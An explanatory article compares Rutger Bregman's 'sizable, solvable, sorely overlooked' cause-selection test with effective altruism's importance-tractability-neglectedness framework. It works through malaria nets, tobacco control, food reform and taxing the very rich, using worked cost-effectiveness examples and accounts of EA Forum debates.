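# Rutger Bregman's "sizable, solvable, sorely overlooked" test for choosing causes

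## The three criteria and effective altruism's framework

The "sizable, solvable, sorely overlooked" (SSS) test is a rule of thumb for deciding which of the world's problems to work on. Its advocate is Rutger Bregman, the Dutch historian who earlier wrote *Utopia for Realists* and *Humankind*. His book *Moral Ambition* came out in Dutch in March 2024 and in English in spring 2025. Alongside the Dutch edition, he and four co-founders launched the School for Moral Ambition, an Amsterdam nonprofit. The School runs fellowships that move professionals into work on problems it has selected, and organises "Circles", small groups whose members help one another find more useful careers. The SSS test closely resembles a method effective altruists have used for more than a decade to compare causes, meaning problems to which people give careers or money. Effective altruism is a movement and body of research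 that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good.

Bregman starts from a complaint about wasted talent. In a 2024 interview with Big Think, an online magazine, he cited an estimate by the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent that about a quarter of workers in rich countries consider their jobs useless. People who leave such jobs need a way to decide where to go next, and the School offers them the test.

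### What each criterion means

The School for Moral Ambition defines the three criteria in its article *What World Problem Do You Want to Tackle* (30 April 2024). The School opens with career advice, arguing that the problem you work on matters more than your profession because a brilliant lawyer at the wrong company doesn't make the world better.

A problem is sizable if solving it would do a lot of good. The School tells readers to ask how many people or animals a solution would help, and how much the help would matter to them. Its example is climate change, which affects the whole world.

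The "solvable" criterion concerns the plan more than the problem. The School asks whether there is convincing evidence that an approach will work, and gives two examples of plans that went wrong. Australian researchers concluded in 2019 that 40 to 70 percent of donated medical devices go unused, because the devices do not work or do not suit the setting, or because nobody trained the staff. In the other example, a company gave away a pair of shoes for every pair it sold, and researchers found that the shoes made no difference to the recipients' lives.

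A problem is sorely overlooked if so few people work on it that the easy gains are still there. The School again uses climate change as its example, observing that governments already spend billions on greener electricity while sustainability in farming gets much less attention. But climate change as a whole passes the first criterion, while only one part of it, farming, passes the third, and that part is a smaller problem. Anyone applying the test has to define the problem first and then use the same definition for all three criteria.

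The wording of the test varies. Bregman spoke of "sorely neglected" problems in another interview with Big Think, and the School for Moral Ambition's *our 7 founding principles* uses "biggest, most neglected, yet fixable". The underlying idea is commercial, and Bregman told Big Think that people who want to do good should think like entrepreneurs and look for a gap in the market. His interviewer gave the example of mending an elderly neighbour's fence, which is solvable and neglected but not sizable. The School's model of a good choice is Rob Mather, who settled on malaria after comparing several diseases and problems of poor countries.

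### The ITN formula

Effective altruists call their method the ITN framework, for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The most explicit version is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement. 80,000 Hours credits the framework to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

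The quantity that matters is how much good the next dollar or the next year of work would do. Economists call this marginal cost-effectiveness, as opposed to the average good done by everything spent so far. It is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours breaks it into three pieces:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

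Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the shared terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

In an example with invented numbers, disease B destroys ten times as many years of healthy life as disease A but attracts a hundred times as much money. Doubling the budget for either disease would solve a tenth of the problem. If progress is even across the doubling, each 1 percent of extra resources solves 0.1 percent of the problem.

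| Invented figures | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost annually | 1 million | 10 million |
| Annual spending | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Importance: healthy years gained per 1% solved | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra dollar | 0.000002 | 0.00000002 |
| Healthy years gained per extra dollar | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
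| Cost of one healthy year | $500 | $5,000 |

The smaller disease scores ten times higher. Disease B would match it only if doubling its budget solved the whole problem instead of a tenth of it. Treating every dollar of a doubling as equally effective is a simplification. 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish, probably logarithmically, because people take the best opportunities first, so the first dollars would do more than the last.

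Real problems differ by such large multiples that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten and adding points is equivalent to multiplying the factors. Disease B gains two points over disease A for its size but loses four for being less neglected, so it ends up two points behind. That is a close call by 80,000 Hours' standard, since the organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a hundredfold difference. It recommends taking the totals with "a lot of salt" and does not believe the 10,000-fold differences in effectiveness that its scores sometimes imply between problems.

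### A checklist beside a product

The two methods share three headings but combine them differently. The School describes properties that a good problem should have, but gives no units for measuring them, no weights for trading one against another and no rule for ranking two problems that both pass. It also sets no threshold, so readers have to decide how large is sizable. With diseases A and B, a reader would probably pick A because B's field is crowded, and the formula gives the same result. If new research made it possible to solve all of disease B by doubling its budget, the formula would rate the two diseases equally. B would still look crowded on the checklist, and the School's definitions give no way to decide how much extra solvability makes up for that.

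80,000 Hours also has a plain-language version that closely resembles Bregman's. *How to choose which world problem to focus on* advises readers to look for a problem that is big in scale, neglected and solvable. But the organisation still multiplies the three factors. It warns that you probably won't find a problem that does very well on all three, and that an extremely big and neglected one may deserve work even if it seems hard to solve. Someone who treats Bregman's three criteria as separate requirements would reject that problem for failing on solvability.

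Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation that promotes charitable giving, also uses a checklist. Its *SOS Framework* has donors check whether a cause is sizeable, overlooked and solvable, and recommends causes that meet all three criteria. Giving What We Can describes this as the ITN model under another name, and as a starting point for comparing causes. The SSS test seems most fairly read in the same way. A checklist can quickly shorten a long list of causes, and it is much easier for a lawyer considering a career change to use than a table of logarithms.

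The formula's precision depends on uncertain value judgments, especially in measuring importance. To compare unlike problems, 80,000 Hours had to decide how much different benefits are worth relative to one another. Its scoring table counts a 0.1 percent reduction in the risk of human extinction as equal to saving 100 million years of healthy life each year. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and sensitive to people's values, and it invites readers with other values to define scale differently. The School counts both people and animals but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other, or how to weigh people alive now against people born later, so two readers can agree that a problem is sizable and still disagree enormously about its size.

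Neglectedness is the easiest of the three criteria to measure, because it depends on money and staff. But 80,000 Hours treats a low figure as a good sign only where others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as indifference to the people affected. Scientists may instead avoid a problem because they think it hopeless. The organisation gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes, and many scientists believe that doing so is very hard. Bregman's phrase "sorely overlooked" implies that the neglect is a mistake, so a reader needs to know why a problem is neglected before deciding that it meets this criterion.

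The formula treats the three factors equally, but its users do not always do so. The funder Coefficient Giving wrote in *Strategic Cause Selection* (November 2025) that over a decade it had come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which proved difficult to predict. It backed campaigners for more housing in American cities when the cause looked intractable, and they later won major reforms in New York and California. It also funds work in crowded fields if the problem is important enough. Someone applying the SSS test strictly would have rejected both kinds of grant.

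### "Solvable" and "tractable"

The School's "solvable" differs from "tractability", though most summaries treat them as interchangeable. "Solvable" concerns the evidence for a particular approach, and so how confident we can be in it. 80,000 Hours defines tractability as a rate, the fraction of the remaining problem that we would expect to solve by doubling the direct effort on it.

A plan can be solvable in the School's sense but score low on 80,000 Hours' solvability scale, or the reverse. For example, a tutoring programme might have convincing evidence from several good trials, but in a country so short of teachers that doubling the programme would reach only one more struggling pupil in a thousand. It would be solvable in the School's sense, yet earn 2 points out of 8 from 80,000 Hours. If the programme's existing budget is tiny, though, doubling it costs very little, and a high neglectedness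 score makes up for the low solvability score. Research with one chance in ten of ending a disease outright would earn 6 points, because 80,000 Hours scores it like a certain reduction of 10 percent. It would not meet the School's standard, because nobody could offer convincing evidence beforehand that the research will succeed.

This second case covers most science and most political campaigning. 80,000 Hours says that insisting on rigorous evidence would rule out research and advocacy, which have been among the most powerful ways to make a difference. It also counts a small but realistic chance of a huge success as a form of solvability. Its definition was once closer to the School's. In an early version, *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, it looked for support from widely accepted theory, randomised trials or a track record of success.

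The School's principles are also less strict than its article. In its statement on impact, the School warns against "measurability bias" and promises to construct a robust theory of change (a step-by-step account of how an action should lead to a result) wherever numbers are unavailable. "Convincing evidence" may then mean a good argument. This allows campaigns and lobbying to pass the test, and readers must judge which arguments are good enough.

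Using the evidence for a method to choose between causes raises a further difficulty. In *Rutger Bregman on How to Live a Moral Life*, an interview from May 2025, Yascha Mounk pressed Bregman on how anyone can know that a cause is good and will stay good. Bregman replied that people mostly agree about causes, since he has never met anyone in favour of malaria, and that the real disputes are over methods. He gave fair trade as an example of a method that fails, saying economists have found that the extra money ends up with middlemen and never reaches poor farmers. Mounk responded with the example of communism, where the goal itself may have been part of what went wrong. Bregman conceded that causes and methods are not always easy to tell apart. He advised being humble about methods, keeping critics close and getting quick feedback from reality. This advice is sensible, but it applies after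 someone has chosen a cause, and the test is supposed to help them make that choice.

### Bregman and the effective altruists

The School for Moral Ambition presents the three properties in the 2024 article without mentioning effective altruism, but both the School and Bregman have connections to the movement. In the School's *After 10 Years of Writing, It's Time to Take Action* (2024), Bregman recounts visiting Charity Entrepreneurship, a London training programme for aspiring charity founders, and then meeting its only Dutch graduate, Jan-Willem van Putten. Van Putten had set up Training for Good, which ran fellowships placing technology experts in European policy work. Bregman wanted to expand the model, and van Putten became a co-founder of the School. Bregman also told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that after *Humankind* sold better than he expected, he took Giving What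 We Can's pledge to donate 10 percent of his income.

Bregman objects mainly to the movement's tone. Effective altruism "always felt like moral blackmailing to me", he told Big Think in 2024, referring to the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to distant children is like walking past a drowning one. He praised the movement's support for new charities, but said the School wanted to build on enthusiasm instead of guilt. By 2025 he accepted some role for guilt, telling The Great Simplification that the mix was about 20 percent guilt and 80 percent enthusiasm.

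According to the EA Forum's *School for Moral Ambition* entry, Bregman compared effective altruists on the social network X to the Quakers, who were very weird and also very right about some of the fundamental issues of their time. He likened his own movement to the Evangelicals, as the broader, more "normie" movement. Bregman's histories present the Quakers as early opponents of slavery, so the comparison is a compliment of sorts. It also suggests that his movement is meant for a wider audience, which fits a test that keeps the three questions but drops the mathematics. As of July 2026, the guest index of the 80,000 Hours podcast lists no episode with Bregman.

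Effective altruists mostly welcomed the book. Patrick Gruban read the German edition in one sitting and reviewed it in January 2025 on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. He found the ITN framework in it, along with the case for several of the movement's main causes, and recommended it as an easier introduction than 80,000 Hours' own material. He had reservations about how little credit it gives the movement. The book draws heavily on people and charities from effective altruism but discusses the movement itself mainly in connection with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, committed a huge fraud. Only one of the book's more than 500 footnotes mentions 80,000 Hours.

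In June 2025, a local organiser in Lund, Sweden, who posts under the name OGTutzauer, published a fuller comparison, *The EA's guide to Moral Ambition*. It draws on an email exchange with Marijn Scheltens, the School's community manager, who called the SSS framework "incredibly useful for identifying impactful causes". OGTutzauer treats it as the ITN framework with new labels and calls the School a "spiritual sibling", but worries that people who choose by qualitative argument can easily miss the best projects, which may do a hundred times as much good as ordinary ones. OGTutzauer reckons that unless the School's 9,000 members compare causes carefully, they would do about as much good as 90 effective altruists. The figure is more a provocation than an estimate, but it illustrates the drawback of a simpler test that doesn't measure how much good each project does.

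The two movements' critics disagree about Bregman's approach to systemic change. OGTutzauer thinks the School is too ready to pursue systemic change whose effects nobody can measure. *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* (2025), a review of the book in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that Bregman is too suspicious of systemic change and that the result is a shallow exercise in self-help.

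## Malaria: the example used to teach the test

The School for Moral Ambition's model of a good choice is Rob Mather, who began by trying to help one child. By the School's account, he was past 30 when he saw a television documentary about Terri, a girl who had been badly burned at the age of two. Mather had two young children himself and wanted to help, so he phoned a few people and organised a sponsored swim. Those people phoned others, and eventually 10,000 people from 73 countries took part in 150 swims.

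Mather had found that he was good at getting other people to join in, and he looked for a cause where he could do more good with that talent. He ruled out the diseases of rich countries, which already had plenty of support, and listed problems of poorer ones: HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, land mines, clean drinking water, diarrhoea and malaria. He chose malaria and stayed with swimming events. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Against Malaria Foundation*, his new charity held a World Swim Against Malaria in December 2005, paid for its first bednets in mid-2006 and took its present name, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), by mid-2007. In 2009 it won a recommendation from GiveWell, a research organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Mather writes in AMF's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that annual donations have grown from $1 million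 in 2005 to $347 million in the 2026 financial year.

The School calls malaria the prime example of a problem that meets all three criteria, but it doesn't score the other five problems on Mather's list. Size alone would not have settled the choice. Diarrhoeal diseases from contaminated water kill about 505,000 people a year, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026), compared with 610,000 for malaria. The two differ more clearly in solvability. Chlorine is cheap, but GiveWell became considerably less confident that people were using it when outside surveyors checked chlorination programmes in Uganda and Malawi.

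### The School's figures and the current ones

The School describes malaria's size as up to 500 million cases a year and 3,000 dead children a day, which Mather compares to seven jumbo jets full of children. Those figures are too high for today and probably date from around the time he was choosing. UN News (2025), summarising the latest WHO report, gives 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths for 2024. African children under five account for about 71 percent of those deaths, or roughly 1,200 a day, which is just under three jets by Mather's comparison. The newer figures lower malaria's score on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale by less than one point, and the disease still counts as sizable.

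The School also credits investment in malaria control with preventing almost 12 million deaths since 2000. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) raises the estimate to 14 million by 2024, but cautions that rising living standards and urbanisation have probably helped too.

On solvability, the School says that a few hundred nets can save a child's life. Current figures imply about 900 nets per life. The September 2025 version of GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of a net at about $6 and the average cost of saving a life at $5,500, for money that GiveWell sent to AMF between 2022 and 2024.

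### From the price of a net to the cost of a life

Saving a life costs so much more than a net because most nets protect people who would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2021) set out the steps for its 2020 grant to AMF for nets in Guinea.

| Step | Result of giving $4,500 |
|---|---|
| Nets delivered, at about $4.50 each | 1,001 |
| Nets in use (79%) | 795 |
| People under those nets (1.8 per net) | 1,431 |
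| Yearly deaths among them without nets, from any cause | 12 |
| Lives saved, at about 0.6 a year for 2.1 years | 1.3 |
| Lives saved after allowing for other funders | 1.0 |

About 1,419 of the 1,431 people would have lived through the year without a net. The nets prevent only about one in twenty of the deaths among the other 12 or so, partly because people also die of other things. The final row accounts for neglectedness. GiveWell expects other funders to move some of their money elsewhere when it pays for nets, so it subtracts the lives that money would have saved.

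The School's donated medical devices mostly fail at the second of these steps, with 40 to 70 percent unused, compared with 21 percent of the nets in Guinea. Its donated shoes failed at the fifth. In both cases a charity could still report delivering an impressive number of items.

The evidence that nets work includes a recent study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where net campaigns reach different provinces at different times. In GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. They found that the campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths from all causes, but that protection faded quickly. More than 80 percent of children under one slept under a net in the months after a campaign, but only about half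 did after two years, and about 20 percent after three.

These findings contributed to the largest grant in GiveWell's history. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), the $276 million will buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets (ITNs) and avert about 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per life, less than the foundation's recent average, mainly because malaria is so deadly in the DRC. Without nets, it would kill an estimated 0.88 percent of under-fives there each year, compared with 0.25 percent in Zambia. Only 46 million of the nets are additional, because the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, would have bought some nets itself without the grant. It will now spend that money on delivery.

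All these costs are uncertain. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading part 3*, a post on the EA Forum, examines GiveWell's 2021 model and concludes that the true cost of saving a life could be $20,000 or more. GiveWell rates the DRC grant at 16 times its benchmark for comparing programmes, and it normally requires six times. An error as large as the post suggests would bring the grant below four times the benchmark. GiveWell puts the middle half of plausible values between 5.4 and 20.8 times, so such an error seems possible but not likely.

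### Whether malaria is still overlooked

The School gives two signs that malaria was sorely overlooked: newspapers rarely mentioned it, and in 2004 the world distributed only 5 million long-lasting nets a year. Net distribution has since changed completely. The DRC grant alone will pay for about 30 million nets a year. AMF has now raised more than $1 billion (*US$1 billion raised!*, 2026), about twice the total that the School reported in 2024. UN News puts worldwide malaria funding at $3.9 billion in 2024. That is close to the budget of disease B, the crowded one in the invented example above, but only 42 percent of the amount needed.

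Then governments cut their aid. The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) describes "abrupt and far-reaching cuts in international financing" during 2025. GiveWell warned that countries might sacrifice prevention to keep treating people who were already ill, and made an emergency grant for three million rapid tests in Nigeria. Before the cuts, GiveWell had thought other funders largely covered the good opportunities in malaria treatment, but it has since found gaps and paid to fill some of them. Treatment became more neglected within a year, although the disease and the medicines were the same, so a judgment about whether a cause is "sorely overlooked" can quickly go out of date.

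The effect of the cuts on the death toll can't be measured yet, because WHO's latest totals are for 2024. Jaishree Raman, in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), describes two years of rising cases across the region and blames climate change as well as lost funding. But Malawi, in the same region, counted about 1.8 million cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). Officials there credit nets handed out in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that a cut in net funding may take a year or two to affect case numbers. *Africa Could See 146 Million More Malaria Cases if Funding Falls 30%* (Diarra, 2026) reports a projection that a 30 percent cut would lead to 397,000 deaths by 2030.

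By contrast, the private donors Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation Good Ventures pledged $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 on 30 November 2026. That is $1 billion a year, equal to about a quarter of all malaria funding in 2024. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) acknowledges that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants, but still expects GiveWell to find far more good opportunities than it can afford.

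Mather thinks AMF alone could use another $4 to 5 billion over six years. He has an interest in saying so, but the DRC shows that large gaps can persist in a well-funded field. The Global Fund limits each country to 10 percent of the Fund's malaria money, but the DRC has about 11 percent of the world's malaria deaths and few other large donors. Without the new grant, GiveWell expected about 16 of the country's 26 provinces to go without a net campaign from 2027 to 2029. Coefficient Giving (2026) put the number at 10.

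More funding always makes a cause less neglected, but it reduces the value of the next dollar only if the best opportunities run out. Suppose $5,000 saves a life however much others are spending. Adding 1 percent to a $1 billion budget means $10 million more and saves 2,000 people, while adding 1 percent to a $4 billion budget means $40 million more and saves 8,000. In the ITN framework, neglectedness has fallen to a quarter of its old value while tractability has quadrupled, so the next $5,000 still saves one life. Someone with just the School's checklist would see only that the field had become four times as crowded.

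GiveWell's estimates roughly fit this pattern. It put the cost of saving a life through AMF at $4,500 in 2020, $5,500 in 2022–2024 and about $4,100 for the DRC grant, though its methods changed over those years and the countries differ. Vitamin A supplements cost less per life saved in 2022–2024, at about $3,500, but GiveWell says that it and other donors already fund them in most of the countries where they are cost-effective. Malaria nets can absorb far more money than the supplements can.

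More people died of malaria in 2024 than in 2015, as Reid points out, which is more awkward for the School's example. GiveWell is considering a public report on why the disease hasn't declined despite more than $1 billion of its funding for prevention. Part of the reason may be that this funding is small relative to the problem. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Over ten years, that is 20,000 a year, or about 3 percent of annual malaria deaths, too few to stand out in global estimates. Malaria is solvable in the School's sense because nets reliably save lives, and that can be true while the world as a whole makes no progress against the disease.

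Large donors can also cause the neglect they later find, by leading other funders to give less. GiveWell will provide about two thirds of the money for the DRC's next round of net campaigns, and it worries that other funders may spend less on malaria there as a result.

### Climate change and the size of the problem

In its climate example, the School judges size for the whole climate problem but neglect for farming alone. 80,000 Hours advises people to fix the scope of a problem before they score it, and malaria shows how much changing the scope between scores can matter.

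A region with a tenth of the world's malaria deaths and a tenth of the funding would have 61,000 deaths and $390 million a year. Its importance would be ten times lower than that of malaria as a whole and its neglectedness ten times higher, so the two differences would cancel and an extra dollar would do as much good there as it does worldwide. But if someone combines the region's neglectedness score with the worldwide death toll, the result is ten times too high.

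The School's checklist favours narrow problems even when the reader uses one definition throughout. Anyone who keeps dividing malaria into smaller problems will eventually reach malaria in a single district, with a budget of a few thousand dollars, which almost everybody would call sorely overlooked. The small size of that problem should count against it, but the School sets no minimum, and a few preventable child deaths are hard to dismiss as small.

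Narrowing a problem is useful when it uncovers a real difference in need or funding. The DRC is a better place for the next net than Zambia because malaria kills a much larger share of its children, and the Global Fund's cap leaves many of them without nets. Farming could be a similar case. If it caused a fifth of global warming and received a twenty-fifth of climate spending, extra money there would do five times as much good as the average across climate work, assuming both were equally tractable. If it received a fifth of the spending, extra money there would do no more good than the average. The School's article gives neither farming's share of warming nor its share of spending, so readers can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

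## Tobacco, farming and tax: the causes the School chose

Malaria is the School's prime example of a good cause, but none of its career fellowships is about malaria. Its fellows work to counter the tobacco industry, change farming and raise taxes on the very rich.

### From longlist to fellowship

The School's research team began with a longlist of more than 30 neglected global problems. According to *Put your ideals to work*, on Rutger Bregman's website, the team spent about 1,000 hours on research and interviewed more than 50 experts. Its top two causes were fighting the tobacco industry and the "protein transition", a shift from meat and dairy towards other sources of protein. The research time averages less than a working week per problem, though the finalists presumably got more. The page doesn't list the other problems or give any scores. Bregman also mentions pandemics and threats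 to democracy there, but doesn't explain why neither became a fellowship.

In *The Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained* (2026), the School says that besides applying the SSS test, it looks for problems where "talented generalists" can create the most impact. A lawyer or marketer can learn to lobby in a few months but can't become a vaccine researcher in that time. This may be why malaria is not among the School's causes, since the Against Malaria Foundation mostly needs money for nets.

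Tax came later and had its own research team of three, led by Auke Lamers, a former tax adviser who lectures at Tilburg University. The team consulted experts and read the scientific literature. Its published findings, in The School for Moral Ambition's *‘Tax the Rich’ Sounds Simple. Here’s How We Actually Get It Done* (2025), cover which tax policies to pursue but don't compare tax with other causes.

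Each fellowship lasts seven months, with one month of training and six at a charity, think tank or other host organisation. The School for Moral Ambition's *Career Fellowships* gives the stipend as €4,000 a month before tax in Belgium, adjusted for the cost of living elsewhere. Applicants need at least five years' work experience. One application covers the tobacco, tax and European food programmes, and the School may move people to a cause they didn't pick. Fellows in the American food programme must first raise the money for their own placement, normally $70,000.

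The profiles in The School for Moral Ambition's *Follow our fellows* give these totals, including part-time and associate fellows:

| Cause | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Current, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Food, Europe | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Food, United States | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Tax | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 16 | 42 |

The School now lists "AI in Europe" as a fourth cause, but that cause has no career fellows yet. In 2026, a separate summer programme placed 12 university students with hosts ranging from Save the Children to the coconut water company Vita Coco. The School therefore seems to choose causes much less strictly for students.

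The School reports its results in *Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here’s Our Impact So Far* (2025). More than 1,400 people applied for the first two rounds, and 16 of the first 22 fellows were still working in their new fields. Host organisations rated the fellows 9.4 out of 10. Erin Roman became director of Smoke Free Partnership, a Brussels coalition, and two other tobacco fellows founded a campaign group, Impact Unfiltered. Moldova passed stricter tobacco laws after one of the two founders, Joachim Verheyen, testified before its parliament during his fellowship.

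These results show that the School can move people into new careers, but they are weaker evidence of how much good the moves do. Moldova was already debating stronger laws when Verheyen arrived, and the School doesn't estimate what would have happened without him. GiveWell's calculation for bednets estimates the lives saved by the nets delivered, but the School hasn't made a similar estimate for its career moves.

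### Tobacco on the three criteria

Tobacco easily meets the "sizable" criterion. It kills more than eight million people a year, about 13 times as many as malaria. ANU Policy Brief's *Want to Close the Gap?* gives the same death toll. The School for Moral Ambition's *Abolish the Tobacco Industry* (2024) also uses the jumbo jet comparison, equating the toll to more than fifty crashes a day.

Counting deaths overstates how much more harm tobacco does than malaria, because smokers usually die much later in life than children with malaria. Suppose the average person killed by malaria loses 60 years of life and the average person killed by tobacco loses 15. Tobacco would still account for about three times as many lost years as malaria.

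The strongest evidence that tobacco is a solvable problem comes from taxes. The School for Moral Ambition's *Tobacco Is One of the Deadliest Industries of Our Time* (2025) says higher taxes have repeatedly reduced smoking, particularly among young and poorer people. The Gates Foundation's *Tobacco Control* says tobacco control policies save lives and highlights taxation, which also raises money for health programmes.

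A fellow can only improve the chance that a government will raise a tax. Suppose tobacco kills 100,000 people a year in a country, and a $2 million campaign has a one in ten chance of bringing a tax rise forward by two years. If the tax would cut those deaths by 5 percent, success would prevent 10,000 deaths. On average, the campaign would therefore prevent 1,000 deaths at $2,000 each, about half the cost of saving a life with nets in the DRC. If the chance of success is one in a hundred, the cost rises to $20,000 per death prevented, nearly five times the cost with nets. The School's tobacco explainers contain no such estimate, although the result depends heavily on the chance of success, which campaigners have to guess.

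The School also wants governments to go much further than taxing cigarettes and end their manufacture and sale altogether. Evidence that taxes work doesn't show that a ban would. The School reports that New Zealand scrapped its planned ban to pay for tax cuts. It also calls tobacco revenue a "second addiction" for governments, which suggests that taxes, the best-proven policy, could make a ban harder to achieve.

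Campaigners call a complete phase-out the "tobacco endgame". BMJ's *Making Tobacco Endgame Inevitable* (2026) describes a report on the subject by Action on Smoking and Health, written with the School and Johns Hopkins University. It attributes the endgame's low place on political agendas partly to inconsistent definitions and low awareness outside tobacco control. Better communication could fix both, and the School recruits communicators. It is much less clear whether better communication would also overcome governments' need for revenue.

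On whether tobacco is "sorely overlooked", the School mostly describes the tobacco industry. The industry's annual turnover is nearly $900 billion. By the School's figures, companies earn about a penny per cigarette and one person dies for every million cigarettes, so eight million deaths a year correspond to roughly $80 billion in annual profit. In *Europe’s biggest policy fights need more than politicians* (2026), van Putten calls Europe's public health groups "chronically understaffed" but gives no budget or headcount for them.

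Lobbying by a rich tobacco industry makes progress harder, so in effective altruism's terms it counts against the cause's tractability and doesn't show that the cause is neglected. Counting it as a sign of neglect treats an obstacle as a reason to choose the cause. The number of people already working on tobacco policy would settle whether it is neglected. Ten fellows would enlarge the field in Brussels by a tenth if 100 people already worked there, but by only a hundredth if 1,000 did. The School's advertisement for its *Fellowship Summit 2026* mentions "billion-dollar funding gaps in tobacco control", but a funding gap is the extra money campaigners want and doesn't show how much they already have.

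### The dispute over abolition

In December 2025 a user called groundsloth criticized the School's goal on the EA Forum, in a post titled *Epistemic Humility vs. Tobacco Abolition*. The School argues that smoking is mostly not a free choice, because more than two thirds of smokers want to quit and most started in their teens. Groundsloth replies that people also regret their diets and their time on social media, but hardly anyone thinks the state should ban either. Groundsloth adds that if two thirds of smokers started before 18, a third started as adults, yet the School wants to abolish the whole industry.

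Groundsloth's main complaint is that estimates of tobacco's harm, including those by GiveWell and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), count the years of life that smokers lose but not the pleasure they get from smoking. According to one study, each cigarette takes about 20 minutes off a smoker's life, and groundsloth thinks a rational person might accept that loss. At that rate, though, someone who smokes 20 a day loses nearly seven hours of life daily.

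The first reply points out that governments often ban things that some people enjoy, and don't need to prove that nobody benefits. A ban may be the only effective way to keep cigarettes from minors, and nobody can tell beforehand which new smokers will be glad they started. The commenter suggests imagining that every smoker was cured of addiction, then asking how many would choose to start again. If few would, the lost pleasure matters little to the total.

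Other commenters defend groundsloth. One says that disagreeing about how much enjoyment counts is different from leaving it out of the model. Another suspects that some smokers only say they want to quit because smoking carries a stigma. Commenters also debate whether abolition is possible, given that more than a billion people smoke and that South Africa and Bhutan both reversed recent bans. A defender of the School concedes that its goal is "somewhat hyperbolic" for now, though perhaps realistic over 75 to 100 years, and argues that a failed campaign could still raise the legal age for buying cigarettes. The defender adds that many governments and drug companies already work on groundsloth's alternative, which is to educate the public and help people quit.

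That last reply uses the "sorely overlooked" criterion, and the doubts about prohibition concern "solvable". Neither side rejects the test. They disagree mainly about what "sizable" includes. The School defines it partly by how much a solution would matter to the people it helps, so smokers' own preferences already count.

Whether a smoking ban does more good than harm can depend on how many smokers really want to quit. If two of three smokers want to quit and a ban is worth 10 units of wellbeing to each, it does more harm than good only if the third, who would rather keep smoking, loses more than 20 units. But if one of the two who say they want to quit doesn't mean it, the ban helps one person and hurts two, and it does more harm than good if those two lose just over 5 units each. Better surveys could narrow this part of the dispute, but they could not settle it for someone who believes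 that adults have a right to shorten their own lives, whatever the totals. The philosopher Peter Singer takes the opposite view, arguing in Project Syndicate that a state that may ban marijuana should find a cigarette ban easy to accept.

### Farming and food

The case for food reform combines three problems with different victims. The School for Moral Ambition says in *Our Food System Is Reaching Its Limits* (2025) that livestock and their feed take up 80 percent of farmland but provide 17 percent of the world's calories. Food production causes about 26 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. People kill around 150 billion farmed land animals and fish each year, and in the United States about 99 percent of farmed animals live in factory farms.

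Whether animal farming is a larger problem than tobacco depends on how much an animal's suffering counts, which the School leaves open. If a year of a chicken's suffering counts for even a thousandth of a healthy human year, the number of animals could make farming the larger problem. If it counts for nothing, the case for working on farming rests on climate, pollution and diet.

The evidence for a solution is weaker than the evidence for tobacco taxes. The School wants faster approval of new foods, more funding for plant-based and cultivated meat (grown from animal cells) and better coordination between farmers and companies. It cites no country where such policies have reduced meat consumption.

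The School calls animals the "most neglected stakeholders" in the food system, but this describes how people treat them, not how much anyone spends on the problem. It also says reformers are up against €387 billion in EU farm subsidies, without giving the period. Van Putten puts these subsidies at more than €50 billion for 2024, so the larger figure must cover about seven years. As with tobacco, the subsidy total measures the resistance reformers face rather than how neglected the problem is.

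### Taxing the very rich

The School's tax explainer argues in detail that the tax system is unfair. In the Netherlands in 2016, the average taxpayer paid 45 percent of income in tax and billionaires paid 17 percent, according to research by the economist Gabriel Zucman and colleagues. The very rich gain mostly from rising share values, and governments usually don't tax those gains until the owner sells. Owners can borrow against their shares instead. Jeff Bezos's wealth grew by $127 billion between 2006 and 2018, and he paid $1.4 billion in federal tax, or 1.1 percent of the gain.

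Zucman estimates that a tax on billionaires could raise up to $250 billion a year. The good this does depends on how governments spend the money. The School also hopes to limit the political power of the rich, a benefit even harder to compare with preventing deaths from tobacco.

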